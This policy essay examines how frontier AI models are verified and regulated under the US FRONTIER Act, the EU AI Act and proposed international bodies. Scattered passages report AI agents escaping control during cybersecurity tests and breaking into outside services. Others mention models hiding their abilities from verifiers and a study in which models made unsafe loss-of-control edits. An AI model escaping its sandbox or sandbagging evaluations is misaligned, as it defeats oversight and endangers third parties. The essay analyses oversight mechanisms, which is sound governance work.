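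A more useful model could be more dangerous and still pass. Suppose two models have identical safeguards and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, or 1,000 expected deaths. The first passes because medical researchers are likely to save 2,000 lives with it, while the second fails because it only writes advertising copy. Society often accepts more risk for a larger benefit, but much of the evidence about benefits would come from the developer, which has an incentive to be optimistic. An IVO chosen for its skill in testing hacking or biological capabilities might have no particular ability to check a forecast about medicine.

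IVOs would also need a baseline for measuring a model's benefit. If a competitor sells a model that is almost as good, the public would lose little by waiting for the new model, so its additional benefit is small. Compared with having neither model, the benefit might be enormous. The text supports either comparison, so two IVOs that agree about the risk could reach opposite conclusions by choosing different baselines.

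The standard should still mention benefits, because nobody can rule out every catastrophe and a cautious IVO that weighed only risk could reject every frontier model. A numerical limit on risk would be clearer, but current tests could not show that a model met one. The Under Secretary could improve the standard by specifying the baseline and, if the statute allowed it, requiring any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

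### When verifiers disagree

To obtain a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its own benchmarks, methods and procedure for recommending improvements. The Under Secretary would have to find that the IVO was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. A plan that counted a model's total benefits and one that counted only its advantage over competitors could both pass this review, so verifiers answerable to the same official could still interpret the standard differently.

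Each developer would normally have only one IVO, so two IVOs would rarely judge the same model. Most disagreements between them would appear as one company passing and another failing with similar safeguards. A customer comparing two favourable reports would have to find out how strict each IVO was. In the earlier example, a ruling helped the six customers because they all followed the same one, which they could not do if each trusted a different verifier.

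Many firms can apply one standard consistently if somebody keeps clarifying what it means. For instance, thousands of US accountants audit companies, but one board writes the main accounting standards and clarifies them when practice diverges. The Under Secretary could do the same through the rules the bill requires on minimum standards for assessments, preferably by publishing worked cases and explaining the reasoning. IVOs would then compete mostly on how well they gather evidence, and much less on how they interpret the statute.

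The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. If a second IVO contradicted the first, the bill does not say which opinion would prevail. The official's strongest tool would be the first IVO's licence, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
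- A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified do not meet the standard, unless the IVO identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to comply with its other duties under the verification system.

The fourth ground would require the Under Secretary to interpret the standard, because nobody can decide that a model fails it without first deciding what it means. But revoking a licence is a drastic way to correct one bad reading. If only three IVOs had licences, revoking one would remove a third of the market, and an official who had to revoke a licence after a finding might avoid making the finding.

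None of the grounds specifically covers excessive strictness. A developer that thought its IVO had misread the evidence would have no appeal under the bill, unlike a stockbroker disciplined by FINRA. It could wait for the Under Secretary to order another assessment, or it could hire a different IVO. Changing verifiers might become developers' main recourse.

An IVO that lost its licence could presumably challenge the decision in court under general administrative law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. A judge might therefore decide whether "anticipated benefits" means total or additional benefits. Judges would be much less willing to redo the weighing, and a ruling could come long after the disputed model was obsolete.

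### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce would have the power to stop a model. An IVO would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it thought a model fell short of the standard in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order before making the full written finding required for a final order. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it, but could also choose the hearing officer.

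A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on current facts. Each violation of either order could cost up to $10 million per day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

A federal court in Washington could review a final order and would set it aside if it was arbitrary or contrary to law. Until a final order replaced it, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional claims. The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have ended before Anthropic could challenge them on non-constitutional grounds. The bill would still have helped the company by giving it the preliminary reasons and giving Congress a copy of the order within three days.

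The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use export controls for other reasons, such as foreign espionage. If they gave as little explanation as Lutnick did in June, a court would first have to determine why they had acted.

Part of the definition of an imminent catastrophic risk is broad. The risk must be "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. This could mean that the disaster must be close, or only that the chance of it must exist today, even if the disaster might be years away. On the second reading, an IVO could approve a model because its benefits outweighed the risk, and the Secretary could then suspend the model for that same risk. The court would probably have to choose between the readings.

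### What happens when developers choose the verifier

Suppose three verifiers each have an independent 0.2 chance of passing a dangerous model. If all three must approve a model, a dangerous one gets through with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. If the developer needs only one approval and can try the same three verifiers, the probability is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488.

| Rule | Chance a dangerous model passes | Chance a safe model is blocked |
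|---|---|---|
| One assigned verifier | 20% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Any one approval is enough | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three verifiers to approve a model makes it very unlikely that an unsafe one passes, if their errors are independent, but it blocks more than a quarter of safe models. A majority rule passes fewer unsafe models and blocks fewer safe ones than a single verifier does, though it costs three times as much and gives three organisations access to the developer's secrets.

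Verifiers' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because verifiers may use the same benchmarks and a model that hides its abilities in tests could fool all of them. Suppose that 10 percent of dangerous models have a flaw that no verifier can detect, and that each verifier independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each verifier then passes 20 percent of dangerous models. Requiring all three to approve would reduce that to about 10 percent, compared with 0.8 percent if their errors were fully independent. Competition would help most if the verifiers used different methods, which favors letting IVOs write their own plans as long as they share one interpretation of the standard.

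The FRONTIER Act would make the worst kind of verifier shopping harder. A developer could not secretly commission three reports and submit the best, because IVOs would send unfavourable reports directly to the Under Secretary. But King notes that each very large developer would choose its own IVO, and the bill does not clearly stop it from switching to another. A developer could study the candidates' plans and records and choose the most lenient before any assessment began. If that IVO passed 40 percent of dangerous models, the relevant risk would be 40 percent, whatever the market average.

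King expects competition to improve quality because no developer wants a verifier that charges more or is known for being slow or incompetent. But developers have weaker reasons to want a verifier known for finding expensive problems than to want a fast, inexpensive one. Very few companies are large enough to need a verifier, and a verifier with three clients paying equal fees would lose a third of its income if it offended one of them. King answers that the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a verifier that did biased or shoddy work, but the department would first have to notice that the work was poor.

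The threat of lawsuits would give an IVO little added reason to be careful. Even a careless IVO would be immune from claims over catastrophes involving models it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that its wilful misconduct caused. Without some protection, though, perhaps no firm would take the work, because one catastrophe could bankrupt it.

### Evidence from factories and bond ratings

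*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment testing what happens when inspectors no longer depend on the companies they inspect. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where the state already required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

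The new system assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For particulates, they reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their honesty or skill.

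The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order another IVO to check a result, much like the repeat measurements, but the Act doesn't require such checks. It would also leave most of the rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary, who could use them to restrict how developers choose and pay verifiers. A developer might argue, though, that the statute doesn't allow central assignment.

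A second team can measure a smokestack's true level of pollution, but no instrument can show that a model's benefits outweigh its risks. Assigning independent verification organizations (IVOs) at random would therefore address bias, which concerned Locke, but not honest disagreement, which concerned Hobbes. It could even make the disagreement more visible, because developers assigned a strict verifier would complain, but their complaints would be useful evidence that the standard needed clarifying.

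Bond ratings show a similar risk that can arise when raters are paid by those they rate. Moody's started charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher on average while it was the only one charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The timing is consistent with the concern that raters favor those who pay them, though the comparison does not prove that the higher ratings were wrong.

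*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. Issuers could choose among the agencies, so each agency had a reason to please them. An AI verifier would face the same pressure unless someone other than the developer chose it or controlled its fees.

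### State schemes and the companies' own plans

Under the original version of California's SB 813, introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could use certification as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. This would encourage developers to take part voluntarily, but it would also make lenient verifiers more attractive, because developers would be buying protection from lawsuits and injured people would bear the cost of a verifier's mistake.

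California's registry of evaluators meets a more basic need, which is for customers and officials to know who offers this work. An evaluator could be listed without any judgment of its quality, whereas a licence under the FRONTIER Act would mean that an official had approved the verifier's methods. Connecticut is piloting private verification. A pilot would be most useful if it sent the same system to several verifiers and published how often they disagreed, because nobody yet knows whether the error rates in the example above are too high or too low.

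OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would prevent developers from shopping for a verifier by sending them all to the government's testers at CAISI. But those testers could not block a release, so OpenAI and other developers could ignore their conclusions. The FRONTIER Act also provides less power to block releases than it first appears to, but it at least lets the Secretary stop a model in an emergency.

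Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would not require evaluators to have licences, according to The Next Web. No official would approve their methods in advance, and none could remove a careless evaluator from the market by revoking its licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge's decision has an advantage over a secretary's order because it would give every developer a reasoned interpretation to follow, but the model might stay in use while the judge considered the evidence.

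Gottheimer's objection that private testers lack security clearances is serious for IVOs that assess cyber and biological risks. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialised work, but that helps only if a suitable subcontractor has the clearances.

### State laws and the bill's prospects

The bill introduced in July would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Its supporters describe the clause differently. King writes that it would override new state rules, while the Office of Rep. Trahan says it is aimed at existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. If the bill passed in that form, a court might have to decide whether "new" covers SB 53, which was already in force.

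Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, objected that the state laws would lose force immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's timetable supports part of this complaint. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. Even if the Under Secretary issued that licence on the same day as the rules, developers could wait about 18 months after enactment before hiring an IVO.

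Trahan has since changed her position on state laws. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill that would set a national minimum and leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Another interpreter would have to decide which laws are more protective, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. For example, a state might require audits only every two years but choose the auditors itself. That law would be weaker than the federal rule on frequency but stronger on independence.

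The revision would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan may go ahead without him. Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a rival bill on testing and audits that would also leave stronger state laws in place (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

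Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a House vote in December. The House had not passed the bill by the start of December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, which probably favours Trahan's version over the original. But Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that at a Washington panel on 1 December, neither the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Fiefia said Utah was considering its own mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors.

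## The European Union: one rulebook, one enforcer for general-purpose models

The European Union has the kind of comprehensive AI law that Fiefia and Butler did not expect Congress to pass. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. One institution enforces the rules for general-purpose models across all 27 member states. Many companies will certify their own high-risk systems, and others will need a certificate from an outside body.

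### Who interprets the rules on models

Article 55 of the Act gives four main duties to the provider of a model with systemic risk (the company that puts the model on the EU market, usually its developer). The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the model secure. The article does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

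The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises providers through its AI Office. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that Article 88 makes this power exclusive, so France and Ireland cannot enforce the rules on models differently. The Commission has also published guidelines on how it interprets the rules, which are not legally binding but will guide its enforcement, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A provider that thinks the Commission has misread the Act can challenge its decision in the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice, whose ruling is final. Because Article 55 is the same for everyone, a ruling against one company would clarify what the others have to do, unlike a California ruling on one company's framework.

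The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its powers escalate:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
3. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
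4. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million, which is much harder to ignore than SB 53's $1 million per violation. Refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

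The EU procedure is fairer than the one Anthropic faced in June, when Lutnick restricted Fable 5 without giving the company access to a file or a chance to respond in writing to preliminary findings. EU rules that took effect on 10 August cover both, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also prompt the Commission to act by issuing a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority and must include reasons and relevant facts. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model, or designate it as a model with systemic risk, which triggers the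 Article 55 duties.

The Commission does not have to do any of this, much as Lutnick did not have to follow the advice of his department's testers. But the panel can issue an alert without the Commission's permission, and its members declare their interests publicly. The Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

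### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and a Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code in consultation with nearly a thousand companies, researchers and other groups. The Commission published it in July 2025 and then, together with the member states, endorsed it as an adequate way to show compliance.

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright, and Meta did not sign.

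Meta still has to comply with the Act and must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting the same duties, whereas a company that refused to sign the Seoul commitments had no obligations under them. Signatories to the Code can better predict how the Commission will regulate them, because it has said it will focus on whether they follow the Code. Following the Code is not, by its own terms, conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

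The safety chapter requires a signatory to write a safety framework and to examine each covered model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It normally has to send the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market and let qualified outsiders evaluate the model. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

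### What signatories decide for themselves

The Code requires measurable risk tiers (the levels at which a signatory must add safeguards) and a safety margin, but each signatory sets its own tiers and its own criteria for how much risk to accept. One signatory might refuse to release a model that can find serious software flaws without help, while another might refuse only if the model can carry out a whole attack. Both could follow the Code, even if the second sold a model that the first would have withheld.

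Better tests would not settle this. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as office assistants, with a simulated user who moved gradually from harmless file edits to a dangerous one. In scenarios based on the Code's loss-of-control category, the models made the dangerous change 93.3 percent of the time on average. A signatory whose tiers concern a model copying itself to outside servers could still reasonably say that unsafe edits to office files don't reach any of its tiers.

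The AI Office can challenge such a reading. It receives signatories' frameworks, can ask a company to justify its tiers, and can evaluate the model itself. Because the law requires companies to mitigate systemic risk, the Office could also conclude that a company had met its own criteria and still broken Article 55. It can therefore assess whether those criteria are adequate, which SB 53 mostly doesn't allow. Like New York's planned office, it could also ask a company what an unclear clause meant.

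The Commission can order mitigation only if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can talk to the provider first, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding. This could prevent a company from dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February.

All this depends on the office knowing enough to dispute what providers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

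### The first enforcement actions

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, including several Chinese firms, dpa reports in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Some requests covered copyright and training data, and others, sent to the developers of the most advanced models, covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

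OpenAI and Anthropic were the first test of the Act because both had lost control of agents during cybersecurity tests. They had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November the office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

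The incidents have already exposed a weakness in relying on companies' reports. Both developers told the Commission about their best-known incidents before the public learned of them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But OpenAI did not report an earlier escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Stricter deadlines would not help with incidents the developer hasn't noticed.

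It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that their agents escaped during that kind of work. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act regulates products and relies on concepts such as placing something on the market. He said experts had not agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer is still testing.

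The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Article 55 supports this, because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. One way to reconcile the two articles is to hold a company that sells a model in Europe responsible for how it developed that model. The Commission has stated that different stages of a model's development do not count as different models, so it could treat an escaped test version and the version on sale as one model. This argument is much weaker if the developer never released the model in any form.

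Article 2(8) has its own exception for "testing in real world conditions". This is probably not the Commission's best argument. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were acting in the real world, but the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. Only the EU's courts can decide, perhaps years after the escapes. Until then, the Commission can enforce its own reading, and a developer that disagrees has to risk a fine to challenge it.

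### High-risk systems and notified bodies

The rules for high-risk systems look more like ordinary product certification. Before selling such a system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, declare in writing that the system meets the Act, and attach the CE mark also used on toys and electrical goods.

For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring, education and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems. An AI system that is part of a medical device goes through the usual procedure for that device, which often involves a notified body, an organisation (typically a private company) that a member state has designated to assess products. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, as developers would choose and pay licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act.

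| | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Self-assessed high-risk system | High-risk system with a notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the norm | EU legislators and the Code's drafters; signatories set their own risk tiers | EU legislators and standards bodies | EU legislators and standards bodies |
| Who interprets it first | Provider | Provider | Notified body |
| Who checks the facts | Provider, outside evaluators and, if it chooses, the AI Office | Provider | Notified body |
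| Who can impose a consequence | European Commission | Mostly national authorities | Notified body, by refusing or withdrawing a certificate; mostly national authorities |

Harmonised standards are meant to reduce the need for interpretation. The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the Act's general requirements into technical specifications. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that it can interpret harmonised standards even though private organisations write them, so it also has the final say on what these standards mean.

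The standards are late. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) found in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that the full set was still unavailable and that work would continue into 2026. The EU has since postponed the rules, which were due to start applying in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), they will now apply to the listed sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

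Autischer and colleagues also tried certifying a system without the standards. They rebuilt software that reads emotions from faces, originally part of an art installation, and assessed it using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The first version failed, partly because its data included too little information about people's race and age to test for fairness. The improved version passed on fairness and reliability, the only two of the catalogue's six dimensions they examined. The assessment led to better software but could not establish that the software complied with the law. Self-assessment would not have been enough anyway, because emotion recognition is one of the few listed uses for which a provider needs a notified body when no harmonised standard exists.

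### What TÜV Rheinland's certificate guaranteed

Europe's worst experience with notified bodies involved breast implants. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants by the time the French regulator took them off the market in 2010.

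The implants carried the CE mark, and TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's design documents and quality system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, but never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. The fraud came to light after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures and the regulator inspected the factory.

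Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt* that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. It did have to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court accepted that the system exists to protect patients, but left national law to determine when a notified body must compensate them.

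National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that year, although in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that in 2015, the highest court annulled the reversal in 2018, and a Paris court found negligence in 2021. A single court had settled the notified body's duties for the whole EU, but whether a woman received compensation still depended heavily on where she sued.

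TÜV Rheinland's certificate was evidence that PIP had an acceptable design and a documented quality system, but it did not establish what was in any particular implant, which was what patients cared about. AI systems are easier to swap than implants, so a provider could show a notified body one version and sell another, or loosen a filter the day after an audit. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but that helps only if someone discovers the modification. After the scandal, the EU required notified bodies to make unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits but does not specify that any must be unannounced.

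### Supervision after release

Nobody in the European system certifies a frontier model. A provider sends the AI Office a report but doesn't have to wait for approval, and the office issues no statement that a hospital or an insurer could rely on. Customers can see who has signed the Code, but signing is only a promise to follow it. The Commission interprets the rules for all providers and can compel them to comply, but it mostly uses that power once a model is on sale or something has gone wrong.

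This suits models that change every few weeks, because 36 evaluators could not approve every version in advance. But a recall may come too late. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. He suggested that regulators clarify which mitigations they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the problem.

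The Act is binding on paper, because a developer that breaks it as the Commission interprets it could lose a great deal. But developers will judge how serious that threat is by the first enforcement decisions. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

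The Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, which is why American and Chinese developers received the August requests. Because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, it can exceed everything a developer earns in Europe. However, a recall covers only the EU market, and no treaty obliges the United States or China to act on the Commission's findings. A developer could also stay out of Europe or keep its most capable model for its own use. According to the Act's recitals, a model used purely for internal processes is generally not on the market, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. A company in California or Beijing could therefore run such a model for years outside the Commission's jurisdiction, even though an escaped agent could attack a European hospital.

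## Certification between countries

A government that cannot control a developer abroad may be able to pressure the developer's home country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries instead of companies. A country without a certificate would struggle to sell AI products to certified countries, and perhaps to buy advanced chips from them.

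### How the International AI Organization would work

The plan has five steps:

1. Countries agree on minimum standards for regulating AI. The paper's example is a licensing system for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Each country licenses and polices its own developers. A country without enough experts can ask the IAIO to monitor companies for it, but still imposes any penalties itself.
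3. The IAIO examines whether a country has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export chips to those countries.
5. As an option, a country has to adopt these trade restrictions to get its own certificate.

The optional fifth step deals with free riding. A government that punishes a country for breaking an agreement loses trade, so each government would rather leave the punishment to others, like the customers in the earlier worked example. Under this step, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate.

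The IAIO would decide what the standards require of governments and leave national regulators to decide what the standards require of companies. Trager and colleagues want governments to have some flexibility in applying the standards, so two certified countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguard.

This division does make leading AI countries more likely to join, because their own officials would do the inspecting. According to the paper, some countries are likely to use international inspections to learn rivals' technical secrets.

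### The aviation and financial models

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes minimum safety standards and audits how well governments supervise aviation, but leaves enforcement to governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, checks whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't. Governments can also act without waiting for an audit. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after an airliner that took off there crashed in the Sinai. ICAO is fairly similar to the interpreter in Hadfield and Weingast's model, which also leaves punishment to others.

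The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, does similar work on money laundering and terrorist financing. It checks whether a country has the right laws and whether they achieve 11 defined outcomes, and it puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Banks elsewhere are then more cautious about doing business with those countries. An AI certifier would also need to check results, since a country could copy California's SB 53 into its own law without hiring anyone to enforce it.

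An AI import ban would be harder to apply than a flight ban. Airport officials know where an aircraft has come from, but a customs officer can't tell whether engineers used a model from an uncertified country to write the software in a car's brakes. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. Until then, officials would mostly have to trust what importers told them.

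### If a leading country stays out

Trade pressure works best on countries that need the members' markets more than the members need their products. The United States and China are therefore the hardest cases. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15 percent.

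Suppose, for illustration, that a leading country earns 100 a year from AI exports, spread evenly over ten foreign markets, and expects meeting the standards to cost it 30. If two markets require a certificate, the country would lose only 20 in exports by staying out of the scheme, so it stays out. If five do, it would lose 50, so it joins. But each of those markets has to risk losing the leading country's models, which may be the best available, before it knows whether enough others will also require a certificate. If three of the five later dropped the requirement, the leading country would have a reason to leave.

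Trager and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They write that if a key state left, the agreement might collapse or continue without compulsory enforcement. The threat to withhold chips would also be much weaker without the United States, because American companies design most leading chips.

The paper suggests starting with a small group of countries and perhaps reserving board seats for those with the most advanced AI industries. Reserved seats would make membership more attractive to the United States and China, but would also give both governments more say over how strictly the IAIO interpreted its standards.

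### Altman's offer of access

Sam Altman raised the idea of a global forum on AI standards with world leaders at a G7 lunch on 17 June 2026, days after the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Two weeks later he proposed in the Financial Times that a US-led forum set standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he hoped it would also guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely.

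Access is a strong incentive for a country with no frontier developer. It would do little to restrain the US government, which would lead the forum and could already cut off the supply. It would also matter less to countries content with Chinese models. Speakers at a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that several firms were already turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable.

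Altman's outline does not specify who would decide whether a member had broken the rules. If the US government decided alone, other members would be subject to the kind of discretion Lutnick used against Anthropic in June. Participants in the July discussion said many members of Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. OpenAI would also benefit commercially from a system that rewards good behaviour with access to products like its own.

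### Nuclear safeguards and the findings on Iran

Altman named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as one of his models. enikos.gr's *AI* reported that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico he would personally prefer a similar AI body within the UN, but would leave its form open so that nobody rejected it merely for being part of the UN.

IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with what a country has declared. A Board of Governors representing 35 countries decides whether the country has complied with its safeguards agreement. If the Board finds non-compliance, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

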